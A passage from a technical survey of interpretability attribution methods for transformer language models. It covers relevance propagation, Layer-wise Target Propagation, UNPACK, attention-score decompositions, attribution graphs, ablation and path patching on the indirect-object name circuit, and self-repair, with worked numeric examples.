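| Gate 1 times content 3, both go to 0 | −3 | −6 | −3 |
| Gate 1 times content 3, only the content goes to 0 | −3 | −3 | −1.5 |

In the first row, freezing the normalisation scale is exact because the state changes direction but keeps its length. The gradient overestimates the effect because it extrapolates from the start of the move, where the state is getting shorter, but the state returns to its original length by the end. For the neuron, the frozen slope is exact when the input falls to zero and worse than the gradient when the input grows. The half rule gives the correct total when both factors fall to zero, but only half the effect when just one does.

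Patching a name swap is probably closest to the first row, since the states on "Alice gave" and "Bob gave" should be of similar length. This fits the results of Rezaei Jafari and colleagues, who used 100 pairs of prompts that differ only in which name plays which role. RelP tracked the true effects of patching better than attribution patching did in all eight models, with the largest gains for the residual stream and MLP outputs. For the MLP outputs of GPT-2 Large, the correlation with the true effects was 0.006 for attribution patching and 0.956 for RelP.

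The gains were smaller for attention outputs. Unlike an ordinary gradient, RelP requires the researcher to choose rules for each architecture. It also needs a suitable second prompt, as attribution patching does. The choice of rules affects the results. In Qwen2 and Gemma, which have gated MLPs, the half rule will underestimate any component that changes only one of the two factors.

Rezaei Jafari and colleagues also used RelP to select sparse autoencoder features involved in subject-verb agreement in the small model Pythia-70M. RelP needed only one backward pass, and the features it selected preserved the model's behavior about as well as those selected with ten-step integrated gradients.

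### Layer-wise Target Propagation

The backward methods described so far modify a gradient. Jantsch and colleagues instead run a decomposition backward. Their method, Layer-wise Target Propagation (LTP), sends the output token's vector back through the frozen network. This produces a vector at every layer and position, called the effective target, which gives the direction in which changing the state would raise the token's logit.

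1. Run the model once and store the attention weights, neuron activations and normalised states.
2. Place the output token's vector w at the final position, after the last layer.
3. In each layer, from last to first, pull the vector back through the MLP and add the result to the vector itself. Then do the same with attention, which also creates vectors at earlier positions.
4. Score each token or component by the dot product of its output with the effective target at the point where it writes to the residual stream.

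The additions in step 3 account for the residual stream, which passes every state on unchanged. Without them, the method would follow only the routes that go through every MLP and every attention stage.

A gated neuron with gate input 1 and content 3 writes 0.731·3 = 2.19 times its value vector. If the value vector has a dot product of 2 with the effective target, the neuron contributes 4.39 to the logit. Going backward, LTP multiplies the content weights by 2·0.731 = 1.46 and the gate weights by 2·3·0.731 = 4.39, halves both results, and adds them to the target. The state's dot product is 3 with the content weights and 1 with the gate weights, so the two paths return ½·1.46·3 + ½·4.39·1 = 4.39, equal to the neuron's contribution.

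Jantsch and colleagues describe the backward step as the inverse of the forward one, but the formulas they derive are transposes. Implementing the method from the general description can therefore give different scores. In the two-coordinate example, the inverse of J would turn (1, 1) into (−1, 1) and give the two parts scores of −1 and 2, while the transpose gives them 1 and 6.

LTP traces credit through the query, key and value paths, and the researcher sets how much each receives. By default, the value path gets half and the other two get a quarter each, while an MLP's gate and content get half each. On short factual prompts, token scores did best in the paper's tests when the content and value paths had 50 to 70% of the weight, but scores for heads and neurons did best at about 20%. The default of half is therefore a compromise, since the best setting depends on what the researcher is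 scoring, even for the same model and prediction.

With attention fixed, LTP's scores would sum to the logit in a model without biases. LTP also sends credit through the softmax, using a rule from AttnLRP, and this breaks the equality. On 200 factual prompts, Jantsch and colleagues report a "normed absolute mean residual" of 0.73. The name suggests that the sum of the scores differs from the logit by an average of 73% of the logit's size.

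The paper describes the loss as small, at about 2.3% of the logit per layer. Over the 32 layers of Llama-3.1-8B, the main model tested, this comes to 74%, so the two figures are consistent. The gap varied little between prompts, with a standard deviation of 0.042. A loss this regular may have little effect on how tokens rank, but it means that an LTP score is not a share of the logit.

Input×gradient had a residual of 1.01 on the same prompts, as would be expected if normalisation made its scores sum to nearly zero. LTP comes closer to completeness mainly because it freezes the normalisation scale.

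Like other methods that score a single logit, LTP assigns no credit to a head that helps "Alice" only by lowering the logit of "Bob". LTP would credit that head if it started from the difference between the two logits.

### UNPACK

Chen and colleagues' algorithm, UNPACK, also works backward through a frozen network, but it passes numbers between components instead of passing a vector through the residual stream. Each head and MLP that wrote to the final position starts with credit equal to its direct contribution to the logit. UNPACK then repeats two stages until all the credit has reached the embeddings.

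The first stage divides a component's credit among its entries, which are the neurons of an MLP or the positions a head reads from. The second divides each entry's credit among the earlier components that contributed to it. A neuron's credit goes to the components that supplied its input, in proportion to how much each supplied. For a head, the credit splits equally among the query, key and value paths.

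Both stages divide a contribution by a total, and the total can be close to zero when positive and negative contributions cancel. UNPACK therefore puts a floor under it. For contributions rᵢ, it divides by

sign(Σ rᵢ) · max( |Σ rᵢ|, β · Σ |rᵢ| )

with β = 0.8. No entry can then receive more than 1/0.8 = 1.25 times the credit being divided. For contributions of 3 and −2.9, ordinary division would turn a credit of 1 into 30 and −29. With the floor, the divisor is 0.8·5.9 = 4.72, and the credits are 0.64 and −0.61.

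These sum to 0.02, so nearly all the credit has disappeared. Less extreme cases also lose credit. With contributions of 3 and −2, the credits are 0.75 and −0.5, which sum to 0.25, so three quarters of the credit is lost. At β = 0.8, the floor takes effect whenever the contributions opposing the total add up to more than a ninth of those supporting it, which is probably common in a network with thousands of neurons. UNPACK's token scores are therefore best read as relative amounts, and Chen and colleagues report them as percentages of the total positive credit.

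UNPACK needs some floor β to rank tokens usefully. With β = 0, it is complete apart from biases, but its token rankings beat their own reversal in a deletion test on only about half of 15 short prompts, no better than chance. With β anywhere from 0.2 to 2, they did so on all 15.

The gradient form of LRP avoids the problem without a floor, because a total close to zero comes with a proportionally small relevance, so the division cancels. In UNPACK, an entry can receive a large credit even when its total is small for unrelated reasons.

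Passing numbers also loses information about direction. Suppose an MLP has two active neurons, one writing (10, 0) and the other (0, 1), and a later component reads only the second coordinate. An effective target would give all the credit to the second neuron. UNPACK uses the output direction for components that write directly to the logit, but further back it divides a component's credit among its entries according to how well each aligns with the component's total output. Here that output is (10, 1), so the first neuron gets 100/101 of the credit and the second gets 1/101, even though the later component reads only what the second neuron writes.

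Chen and colleagues chose this rule over dividing credit according to the attention weights or neuron activations alone. Many heads put a large weight on the start marker but move almost nothing from it. On 50 prompts like the one about Alice and Bob, using the weights alone gave the start marker the highest score 32% of the time, while their rule never did. They did not compare their rule with dividing credit along the direction that the later component reads, which would also discount the start marker.

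In exchange, UNPACK can list each path to a token separately, whereas a backward vector adds together everything that reaches the token. On the name task, one path it finds runs from the embedding of the second "Bob" through the first MLP to the value path of a layer 8 head at the final position. A researcher can also start from a component instead of the logit to see what feeds into that component.

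The number of paths multiplies with every layer, so UNPACK drops any credit below 0.001 when listing paths. A route made up of many paths with little credit each can therefore disappear from the list even if its total is large. This does not affect the token scores, because UNPACK computes them separately by summing over all the paths without listing them.

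## What is lost when the attention pattern is held fixed

Attribution with a frozen attention pattern gives credit for the information a head moved, but not to whatever made the head attend to that position. On many prompts, most of the computation goes into selecting the position.

In the prompt about Alice and Bob, for example, both names are available to copy, and the model has to copy the one that does not repeat. Wang and colleagues used patching to trace this behavior in GPT-2 small to a circuit of 26 attention heads. Duplicate Token heads and Induction heads detect that "Bob" has occurred twice. S-Inhibition heads carry this signal to the final position, where it changes the queries of the Name Mover heads. The Name Mover heads then attend to "Alice" and copy it to the output.

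Suppose a single Name Mover head chooses between the two names, and the output is the logit of "Alice" minus the logit of "Bob". Reading only from "Alice" would add 4 to the output, and reading only from "Bob" would subtract 4. A general preference for names gives both positions an attention score of 2 before softmax, and an S-Inhibition head lowers the score of "Bob" by 3. The scores are then 2 and −1, the attention weights are 0.953 and 0.047, and the head adds

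0.953·4 − 0.047·4 = 3.62

With the attention weights frozen, the attribution is 3.81 for "Alice", −0.19 for "Bob" and 0 for the S-Inhibition head. But without that head, both attention weights would be 0.5 and the output would be 0.

Heads further upstream lose credit too. Duplicate Token heads pass their signal to the S-Inhibition heads through the value path, which a frozen decomposition can follow. But the signal then affects the Name Mover heads through their queries, and the decomposition can't follow it there. The decomposition therefore credits the Duplicate Token heads only for what they contribute by other routes.

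### Why DePass omits the query-key path

Hong and colleagues acknowledge that DePass explains only the value path. One reason they give is that the query-key and value paths are entangled but have different structures, which makes their interactions hard to present in a form people can interpret.

The other is cost. An attention score multiplies the state at the reading position i by the state at the source position j. If each state has M parts, the score has M² terms:

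sᵢⱼ = Σₚ Σₗ x̂ᵢₚ W_QK x̂ⱼₗᵀ / √dₕ

Using ten tokens as parts gives 100 terms for one head and one pair of positions. Using the 11,009 parts that DePass uses for an MLP layer of Llama-2-7B gives about 121 million terms.

Splitting one state at a time avoids this growth. Keeping the source state whole and dividing the score among the parts of the reading state takes only M terms, and so does the reverse. But each split accounts for the entire score, so using both counts it twice, as with the gate and its content. Neither split shows which part of one state matched which part of the other.

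Softmax adds a further difficulty because its output depends only on the differences between attention scores. In the example, the general preference for names adds 2 to both scores, so it doesn't change the pattern.

### Sending credit through queries and keys

AttnLRP carries the attention weights' half of a head's credit back through the softmax with a first-order Taylor rule. Let cⱼ be what the head would add to the output if it read only from position j, and let c̄ be what it actually adds, which is the average of the cⱼ weighted by attention. Raising the score sⱼ slightly changes the output at the rate aⱼ(cⱼ − c̄), where aⱼ is the attention weight. Before any division between values and weights, the rule gives the score

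sⱼ · aⱼ (cⱼ − c̄)

The rates in the example are 0.36 for "Alice" and −0.36 for "Bob". The S-Inhibition head contributed −3 to the score of "Bob", so it gets (−3)·(−0.36) = 1.08. The general preference gets 2·0.36 − 2·0.36 = 0, as it should.

The credit of 1.08 is still far below the removal effect of 3.62, because the head's attention is close to saturated. If the S-Inhibition head lowered the score of "Bob" by 8 instead of 3, its credit would fall to 0.02, even though removing it would still bring the output down to 0.

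LTP uses the same Taylor rule, but its default weight of a quarter for the query path reduces the S-Inhibition head's credit to 0.27.

UNPACK does not differentiate the softmax. It divides the query path's third of the credit in proportion to what each component contributed to the attention score. The result can therefore depend on a constant that softmax ignores. Suppose the S-Inhibition head raises the score of "Alice" by 3 instead of lowering that of "Bob", and the general preference is −1 instead of 2. The scores are still 2 and −1, and removing the S-Inhibition head still makes the two weights equal, but UNPACK gives it a very different score:

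| Credit for the S-Inhibition head | Lowers "Bob" by 3 | Raises "Alice" by 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Frozen attention | 0 | 0 |
| Taylor rule, all credit to the query path | 1.08 | 1.08 |
| LTP, default weights | 0.27 | 0.27 |
| UNPACK | −0.05 | 1.19 |
| Fall in output when removed | 3.62 | 3.62 |

UNPACK gives almost no credit in the first case because nearly all the head's credit belongs to "Alice", whose score the S-Inhibition head did not change. Chen and colleagues separately measure how strongly one component affects another by taking the standard deviation of its contributions across positions, which ignores any constant added at every position. They do not remove such constants when passing credit backward.

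No property of the model determines the weights on the three paths. Conservation requires only that they sum to one, and freezing the pattern puts all the weight on values. Jantsch and colleagues call an equal balance the natural choice when nothing is known about the task, and Chen and colleagues do not test any alternative to equal thirds. For the same head on the same prompt, a frozen decomposition assigns none of the credit to the choice of where to read, LTP assigns half, and UNPACK assigns two thirds.

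### Evidence from the name task

Chen and colleagues tested whether UNPACK follows the right paths by running it on 100 name prompts in GPT-2 small. They started from heads in the known circuit and ranked the earlier heads that fed each one, excluding layer 0. The table gives the median rank of the highest-ranked head with the expected role, and how often any such head appeared.

| Connection | Path | Median rank | Found |
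|---|---|---|---|
| S-Inhibition to Name Mover | Query | 1 | 100% |
| S-Inhibition to Name Mover | Key | 10 | 48% |
| Duplicate Token to S-Inhibition | Value | 1 | 95% |
| Induction to S-Inhibition | Value | 2 | 96% |
| Previous Token to Induction | Key | 3 | 98% |

Wang and colleagues had reported every connection in the table except the one through the Name Mover keys, for which UNPACK's evidence is also much weaker. Combining the three paths worsens the median rank of the S-Inhibition heads from 1 to 4.

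The test is not evidence for equal thirds over other positive weights. Within one path, every head's credit is multiplied by the same weight, so any positive weight would give the same ranking.

A head can also rank high with a small score. With layer 0 included, the median rank of the S-Inhibition heads on the query path worsens to 3. Over all three paths, the strongest S-Inhibition head supplies only 1.5% of the credit entering the Name Mover heads, while two layer 0 heads supply about 13% each.

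Chen and colleagues also compared how token scores reflect the suppression of the repeated name. Their control prompts have three different names, as in "Alice and Bob went to the store. Carol gave a drink to". The credit "Carol" gets for predicting "Carol" measures copying, and the credit it gets for predicting "Bob" measures the effect of its position alone. The suppression value measures how far the credit for the second "Bob" in the original prompt falls from the copying level (0) to the position level (1). The other columns are percentages of the total positive credit.

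| Method | "Carol" for "Carol" | "Carol" for "Bob" | Second "Bob" for "Bob" | Suppression |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LRP with fixed attention | 73.9 | 2.5 | 26.2 | 0.67 |
| AttnLRP | 54.5 | −4.3 | 2.1 | 0.89 |
| UNPACK | 23.9 | 8.7 | 7.3 | 1.09 |

Holding attention fixed shows the least suppression, as expected if part of the mechanism runs through queries. It still shows some, probably because the Name Mover heads attend less to a repeated name and the frozen weights reflect this. But it cannot show that the second "Bob" helped shift those heads' attention away from the name.

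Chen and colleagues caution that the right amount of suppression is unknown, so a higher value does not make a method better. In the larger Pythia models, UNPACK's score for the second "Bob" is clearly negative at three of five sizes, reaching −39.6% at 1.4 billion parameters, but slightly positive at 2.8 billion.

### Varying the weights in LTP

Changing only the attention weights within one method measures more directly what is lost by freezing them. Jantsch and colleagues did this with LTP on Llama-3.1-8B, keeping the MLP's gate and content at half each. They scored tokens in film reviews, and heads and neurons on the name task. Their measure is higher when the top-ranked parts are enough to restore a prediction and when removing them destroys it.

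| Weight on the value path | Tokens, film reviews | Heads and neurons, name task |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6.8 | 54.1 |
| 0.2 | 26.7 | 60.5 |
| 0.5 | 38.3 | 87.7 |
| 1 (frozen attention) | 28.4 | 29.1 |

Freezing attention lowers the result by about a quarter for tokens and by two thirds for heads and neurons, compared with the default of half. Ignoring the value path is also a mistake, especially for tokens. These results come from single runs on one model. The earlier comparison on verb agreement found a small advantage for fixed attention in GPT-2, so the effect of freezing may depend on the model and task.

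These tests also help explain why, on factual prompts, component scores did best with much less weight on content than token scores did. The factual-prompt experiment changed the content weights in attention and the MLPs together. On the name task, component scores do best when values get half of the attention credit and content gets only 10% of the MLP credit, and the measure then reaches 153.4. Most of the advantage of low content weights therefore comes from the MLP gates.

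The weights that perform best may not describe the mechanism. Dividing the non-value half of the attention credit equally between queries and keys gives 87.7 on the name task. Putting four fifths of that half on keys raises the result to 102.0, and putting all of it on queries lowers it to 49.9. This is surprising because the S-Inhibition heads in this task act through queries. Llama may solve the task differently from GPT-2 small, or the extra weight on keys may compensate for errors elsewhere in the method. Tuning the weights on a removal test improves how well the scores predict that test, but it does not show how much of the output each path supplied.

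### Attribution graphs

Anthropic's attribution graphs, which Ameisen and colleagues introduced in 2025, also freeze attention patterns and normalisation scales. They replace the MLPs with transcoders, layers trained to imitate an MLP using a few active features at a time. The features are the nodes of the graph, and each edge gives the effect of one feature on a later one. These effects are linear when attention is frozen.

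Holding the attention pattern fixed can leave out the most important step, as Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) describe in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*. For example, Claude 3.5 Haiku completes "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt" with "Sally". The original graph has a strong edge from "Sally" in the first sentence to "Sally" in the output, but doesn't show why the model read from that word. The team had already acknowledged that such gaps make the graphs useless for many prompts.

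One remedy is to expand each attention score into pairs of features, one from the reading position and one from the source position. The features come from sparse autoencoders trained on the residual stream at every layer. The pairs' contributions, plus terms for biases and for what the autoencoders fail to reconstruct, add up to the attention score. The number of pairs is still quadratic in the number of features, but only active features count, so 50 active features at each position would give 2,500 pairs.

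Kamath and colleagues also calculate how much of each edge passes through each head, to find which heads need explaining. The number of possible routes through successive heads grows exponentially with the number of layers between two features, so they connect only features in adjacent layers, and every edge crosses a single attention layer. With this restriction, however, the effects through MLPs are no longer linear and may hold only for the prompt under study.

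For the "Sally" prompt, the feature pairs suggest that the relevant heads attend to names in general and to names of aunts and uncles in particular. Kamath and colleagues tested this by removing the "name of aunt/uncle" feature from the key side of selected heads without changing their values. The model stopped repeating "Sally" and predicted common aunt names instead. They had to intervene on roughly 3 to 10% of all heads, which they attribute to later heads compensating for the change. Freezing the attention patterns of the other heads cut the number needed by more than half.

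In a longer version of the prompt, with "Aunt Mary Sue", the model predicts "Sue" after the second "Aunt Mary". A "Mary" feature at the reading position matches a feature for the token after "Mary" at the source, while features for aunt and uncle names match each other. The two pairs interact little with each other. A one-sided split could list the same features but not show which ones matched.

The method also helped with two other prompts:

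- The model completes the French for "The opposite of 'small' is" with "grand". Suppressing features for "opposite" at the reading position made it predict words meaning "small" instead.
- On a multiple-choice question about the end of the Second World War, the heads look for a "correct answer" feature. Suppressing this feature on the right option and adding it to a wrong one changed the model's answer.

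These interventions are better evidence than the feature pairs alone, although they cover only a few chosen prompts on one model. The pairs explain attention scores but not the competition between positions that softmax creates. Kamath and colleagues have to look for inhibitory effects by hand, which would be a drawback on the name task, where the model must avoid the repeated name. They also leave the role of positional information for future work.

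*Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances* (Lee, Belinkov and colleagues, 2026) instead looks for small subspaces in which particular features of queries and keys align. Like the work of Kamath and colleagues, it uses the resulting parts to explain attention scores.

### Finding the cause of an attention weight

*Sparse Attention Decomposition* (2024) traces parts of the name circuit by identifying the features that heads use to communicate. Franco, Rohr and colleagues (2026), in *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models*, take a similar approach, but measure each signal's effect on the attention weight after softmax. Their method, ACC++, explains why a head reads from a particular position in four steps:

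1. Split the state at the reading position into the outputs of all earlier components.
2. Split W_QK into pairs of directions by singular value decomposition, a standard matrix factorisation. Each pair has one direction for the reading position and one for the source.
3. Treat each component's output along each direction as a candidate signal, and rank the candidates by their effect on the attention weight, using integrated gradients.
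4. Remove the highest-ranked signals one at a time, recalculating the softmax, until the attention weight falls below a threshold.

The same procedure works for signals at the source position. ACC++ then repeats it for the heads that sent the signals. The number of candidates grows with the number of components times the number of directions, rather than the number of component pairs.

Calculating the effect through the softmax also accounts for competition between positions. In the earlier example, removing the S-Inhibition signal lowers the weight on "Alice" from 0.953 to 0.5, whether the signal had lowered the score of "Bob" or raised the score of "Alice".

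An earlier version of the method used a linear stand-in for the softmax and chose components and directions separately. On the name task in GPT-2 small, ACC++ reduces the average graph from 205 nodes and 639 edges to 85 nodes and 154 edges. In Gemma-2-2B, it reduces the number of edges from 7,086 to 215. Franco and colleagues also removed some of the selected signals from the model, which often affected its performance on the name task.

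A language model then described each signal from the contexts where it was strongest. A signal counted as interpretable if a language-model judge accepted the description significantly more often for those contexts than for random ones. By this criterion, 63% of signals were interpretable in GPT-2 small, 50% in Pythia-160M and 31% in Gemma-2-2B. The criterion separates signals from noise but does not show that a description is complete.

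The graphs also vary between prompts for the same task. In GPT-2 small they depend strongly on the order of the names, and in Pythia-160M on smaller changes in wording. When Franco and colleagues translated the task into other languages, the models reused many of the same components but often sent language-specific signals between them. Averaging over many prompts could hide these differences.

ACC++ has the opposite gap to DePass. Its edges show why each head attended to a position, but not what information the head's values carried from there. It also doesn't divide the logit into shares, so we can't simply add its results to DePass scores to fill in the missing credit.

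## Ablation and activation patching

In ablation, the researcher changes one component and lets the model recompute everything after it, including the attention patterns that a decomposition holds fixed. The component's score is the resulting fall in the output, so ablation needs no rule for dividing credit at a softmax or a neuron. In the earlier example with a single Name Mover head, removing the S-Inhibition head gives it a score of 3.62, its full effect, whereas freezing attention gave it a score of 0.

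### Choosing the replacement

The replacement activation determines what the score means. Suppose a Name Mover head adds 5 to the logit of "Alice" and 2 to the logit of every other name. Its output then indicates both that a name comes next and which name it is.

| Replacement for the head's output | Fall in logit of "Alice" | Fall in logit difference |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | 5 | 3 |
| Average over prompts with other names | 3 | 3 |
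| Value on the prompt with the two names swapped | 3 | 6 |
| Value on the same prompt with "store" changed to "park" | 0 | 0 |

Replacing the head's output with zero removes everything the head writes. Replacing it with its average keeps the part that is the same on every prompt and removes only the choice of name. Patching in the output from the prompt with the names swapped makes the head promote "Bob", so the logit difference goes from 3 to −3. In the last row, the head carries the same information on both prompts, so patching has no effect. Activation patching only measures information that differs between the two prompts.

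Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, found that zero ablation gave noisy results. Zero is an arbitrary value, and later components may rely on a head's average output as a kind of bias. They used averages instead. An average over prompts like the one about Alice and Bob would still contain the information that one name occurs twice, which the model needs for the task, so they averaged over prompts with three different names. They also averaged separately within each of their 15 sentence templates, so that a given position always had the same grammatical role.

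Ablating an input token requires a similar choice. Deleting the token moves every later token to a new position and may leave an ungrammatical sentence. Replacing it with a placeholder keeps the positions but puts an unusual token in the prompt. A third option is to stop every attention head from attending to the token.

### Path patching and the name circuit

Patching a head changes everything downstream of it, so a large effect does not reveal how the head influenced the output. Wang and colleagues developed path patching to test one route at a time. To test whether head A acts through the queries of head B, they:

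1. ran the model on the original prompt and on one with three different names;
2. reran the original prompt, but computed head B's queries as if head A had produced its output from the other prompt, with the heads in between unchanged;
3. recomputed everything after head B and measured the logit difference.

GPT-2 small preferred the correct name 99.3% of the time on the name task, with an average logit difference of 3.56. Wang and colleagues worked backward from the logits, looking for paths that lowered this difference when patched.

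Only a few heads had a large direct effect on the logits. Patching three heads in layers 9 and 10 lowered the logit difference, and Wang and colleagues named these the Name Mover heads. On average, they gave the correct name an attention weight of 0.59. To check that these heads copy whatever they attend to, the researchers applied each head's value path to the state at a name and looked at the highest-scoring output tokens. The name was among the top five more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head. Patching two other heads, the Negative Name Mover heads, raised the logit difference because these heads lower the logit of the name they attend to.

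Wang and colleagues next searched the paths into the Name Movers' queries, which led them to the four S-Inhibition heads in layers 7 and 8. Patching all four made the Name Movers attend more to the first "Bob" and less to "Alice". They did not search the paths into the Name Movers' keys, because they reasoned that "Alice" comes too early in the prompt for its key to hold much information about the task. This may be why their circuit lacks the connection through the keys for which UNPACK later gave weak evidence.

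The S-Inhibition heads depended mainly on their values, and patching the paths into those values identified two Duplicate Token heads and two Induction heads. The Induction heads depended on two Previous Token heads through their keys.

Patching also showed that the signal mainly carries the position of the repeated name. Wang and colleagues replaced the outputs of the Duplicate Token and Induction heads with outputs from sentences in which the repeated name was in a different position. This produced at least 88% of the drop from patching the S-Inhibition heads. Changing the repeated name but keeping its position produced less than 8%. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023) accordingly describes the main part of the signal as making the Name Movers avoid either the first or the second name in the opening clause.

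If the model selects the name that is not repeated, repeating both names should cause errors. Wang and colleagues inserted a sentence such as "Mary had a good day" between the two clauses of a prompt whose answer was "Mary". The model then ranked the wrong name above the right one 23% of the time, compared with 0.7% on ordinary prompts. When the inserted sentence repeated the other name instead, the error rate was 0.4%, so adding a sentence was not enough to cause the errors.

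### Redundant and interacting components

When Wang and colleagues knocked out all three Name Movers together, the logit difference fell by only 5%, though they had expected the model to fail at the task. Other heads had taken over the copying. They gave the name Backup Name Mover heads to the eight with the largest direct effect after the knockout. Four of these behaved much like Name Movers even before the knockout, while the other four had more varied attention patterns.

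The MLPs showed a different kind of redundancy. Removing any one MLP except the first left the model able to do the task, but removing all the MLPs after the first made it fail. Single removals would therefore suggest that most of the MLPs are irrelevant, as in the saturation example, where removing either of two sufficient inputs has no effect.

Interactions cause the opposite error, double counting, as with the gate and its content. Testing groups of components would reveal both problems, but the number of groups doubles with every component added. Arora, Acharya and colleagues (2026) write in *Matryoshka Attribution* that a complete causal account of n components requires 2ⁿ forward passes. For the 144 heads of GPT-2 small, that is about 2 × 10⁴³ passes.

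Redundancy also makes it hard to tell when a circuit is complete. When Wang and colleagues replaced every head outside their circuit with its average, they recovered 87% of the original logit difference. A smaller circuit without the backup and negative heads did about as well, even though the full model can clearly use those heads. They therefore removed the same heads from the circuit and from the full model and compared the effects. These were similar when the removed heads were chosen at random or formed a whole class, such as all the Name Movers. But a search for the worst case found sets of heads whose removal left the two logit differences up to 3.09 apart. The full model evidently has ways of doing the task that the circuit leaves out.

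### Self-repair

The backup heads are an example of self-repair, in which later components respond to a removal in a way that offsets it. To measure self-repair, researchers compare the removal effect with the head's direct effect, which is what the head adds to the logit when everything after it stays fixed. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, define it as

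self-repair = change in logit − change in the head's direct effect

Suppose a head adds 0.5 to the logit. If replacing the head's output removes that entire contribution but the logit falls by only 0.2, self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3.

McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, measured how much later layers compensate for an ablated layer in a 7-billion-parameter model from DeepMind's Chinchilla family. On 1,209 factual prompts, they replaced the output of one whole layer at a time with its value on other prompts, averaging over 15 replacements because single ones were noisy. Compensation was strongest when they ablated middle layers, with later layers restoring about 70% of the lost logit. Wang and colleagues had suggested that models learn to compensate because of dropout, which switches off random parts of the network during training. McGrath and colleagues' model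 was trained without dropout, so dropout cannot be the whole explanation.

They found two kinds of compensation. In the first, another attention layer contributes more to the correct answer, as layer 20 did after they ablated attention layer 18. In the second, a later MLP had been cancelling part of the ablated layer's contribution, and it cancels less after the ablation. If an attention layer adds 1 to the logit and an MLP responds by subtracting 0.7, removing the layer also removes the subtraction, so the logit falls by only 0.3.

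A small removal effect therefore has two possible explanations, and the effect alone cannot distinguish them. Another layer may have taken over only because the head was ablated, in which case the head supplied its full contribution in the original run. Or an MLP may already have been cancelling 0.7 in the original run, in which case 0.3 is a fair measure of the difference the head made.

When the Name Movers are removed on the name task, the two negative heads account for 39% of the self-repair, according to *Copy Suppression* (2023). These heads suppress a name the model is already predicting, so they have less to suppress once the Name Movers are gone. The backup heads compensate through a different mechanism.

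Rushing and Nanda looked for self-repair outside such narrow tasks. They replaced single heads in several model families, including Pythia, GPT-2 and Llama, on ordinary text. Many heads in the later layers showed self-repair, but its size varied greatly from one token to the next. Sometimes the compensation exceeded the original contribution, so removing a helpful head improved the prediction. For some heads, the direct effect on a token barely predicted how removing the head would change the logit.

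A few neurons often provided much of the compensation. In Llama-7B, the neuron that compensated most for one chosen head replaced at least 10% of the head's direct effect in over 40% of cases, although the layer has 11,008 neurons. The neurons that compensated most varied between prompts.

### Normalisation and unusual activations

Some self-repair involves no response from any later head or neuron. Removing a head usually makes the residual stream shorter, and the final normalisation then divides by a smaller number, which enlarges every other contribution. If S is the scale before ablation and S′ the scale after it, Rushing and Nanda show that

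change in logit = (S/S′ − 1) · original logit + (S/S′) · change in direct effect

Suppose the original logit is 10 and the head contributed 0.5. If removing the head shrinks the scale by 2%, so that S/S′ is about 1.02, the logit changes by 0.2 − 0.51 = −0.31. The change in scale offsets almost two fifths of the head's contribution. At a ratio of 1.1, the logit would rise by 0.45, even though the head's contribution was positive.

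Rushing and Nanda observed such rises when they zero-ablated a head in the last layer of Pythia-160M, where normalisation is the only possible cause. For another head in that layer, they looked at the 2% of tokens where it contributed most. The ratio was above 1 on 91% of these tokens when they replaced the head's output with its value on other text, on 99% when they replaced it with an average, and on all of them when they replaced it with zero. Averaged across many layers, normalisation compensated for about 30% of a head's direct effect. They treat this figure as a rough indication because they had to cap extreme values to calculate it. Elsewhere they describe it as 30% of self-repair, which is a different quantity.

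Softmax can hide the effect of a removal in a similar way. Suppose "Alice" occurs twice in a prompt, and a head gives each occurrence a weight of 0.5. Both occurrences have a value of 4, so the head adds 4 to the output. Blocking one occurrence moves all the weight to the other, and the head still adds 4. *Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation* (2025) proves that the gradient with respect to the attention scores also nearly vanishes in such cases.

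These effects are a reason to doubt that models learn self-repair as a skill. Ablation can create combinations of activations that occur on no real input, and the model was not trained to handle them. Rushing and Nanda suspect that much of what looks like self-repair is a by-product of this, though normalisation explains only part of it. They also offer a more substantive explanation, the iterative inference hypothesis. Several heads may be able to do the same job, and the first to do it signals that it is done. If that head is missing, a later one does the job instead. In support, they report that the backup heads start copying names when given the state that the Name Movers normally read. However, induction heads and previous-token heads do not seem to have substitutes.

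Layers also correct each other in an intact model. In *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026) compared what neighbouring layers add to the residual stream. In five of seven model families, including Llama 3, Gemma and Qwen2, the two vectors tended to point in partly opposite directions, with an average cosine similarity of about −0.2. If both vectors have the same length, each layer cancels about a fifth of what the previous one wrote. Patrawala and colleagues also intervened on the earlier layer and found that the next one adjusts its correction to the size of the earlier contribution. Removing a layer in these models should therefore also remove part of the next layer's correction, as with McGrath and colleagues' MLPs. The pattern is absent from GPT-2, where Wang and colleagues first observed backup heads, so it can't explain all self-repair.

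Researchers can limit these problems by using averages or values from other prompts instead of zero, by freezing the normalisation scale, or by patching single paths. Each thing they freeze makes the result less like a removal and more like a decomposition. If everything after the head is frozen, zero ablation gives the head's direct logit attribution. Rushing and Nanda are not very worried about repair when searching for circuits, because a few components usually matter far more than the rest and still stand out after partial repair. Components of middling importance are more likely to be wrongly included or left out.

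### Reducing the number of runs

Ablation takes one run per component, so finding the leave-one-out effect of each token in a 10,000-token prompt (the change in output when only that token is removed) takes 10,000 runs. Attribution patching replaces these runs with a gradient estimate. Other methods still use ablation, but they do fewer ablations or use less compute for each one.

Caching reduces computation without changing the result. In a decoder-only model, removing a token does not affect the positions before it, so their keys and values can be reused. AttriBoT (2025) combines caching with two approximations. It substitutes a smaller model for the original, and it scores large blocks of text before scoring the parts of the important ones. Scoring by blocks fails if two blocks contain the same evidence, because each then appears unimportant and the parts of both go unscored.

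ContextCite (2024) deletes random sets of passages from a prompt and records how likely the model's original answer remains after each deletion. It then fits a surrogate, a sparse linear function that predicts the effect of deletions, and uses each passage's weight as its score. If only a few passages matter, the fit can need far fewer model runs than there are passages.

Unlike single removal, the surrogate averages a passage's effect over prompts in which other passages may be missing too. Suppose either of two passages is enough for an output of 1, and with neither the output is 0. Over the four possible combinations, the best linear fit is 0.25 plus 0.5 for each passage present, whereas leaving out one passage at a time gives both a score of zero. However, a sum of separate weights cannot represent the interaction between the passages, so the surrogate predicts an output of 1.25 when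 both are present.

Arora and colleagues learn the scores by gradient descent. Their method, MAttr, gives each component a mask α between 0 and 1 and blends its computed value with its value on another prompt:

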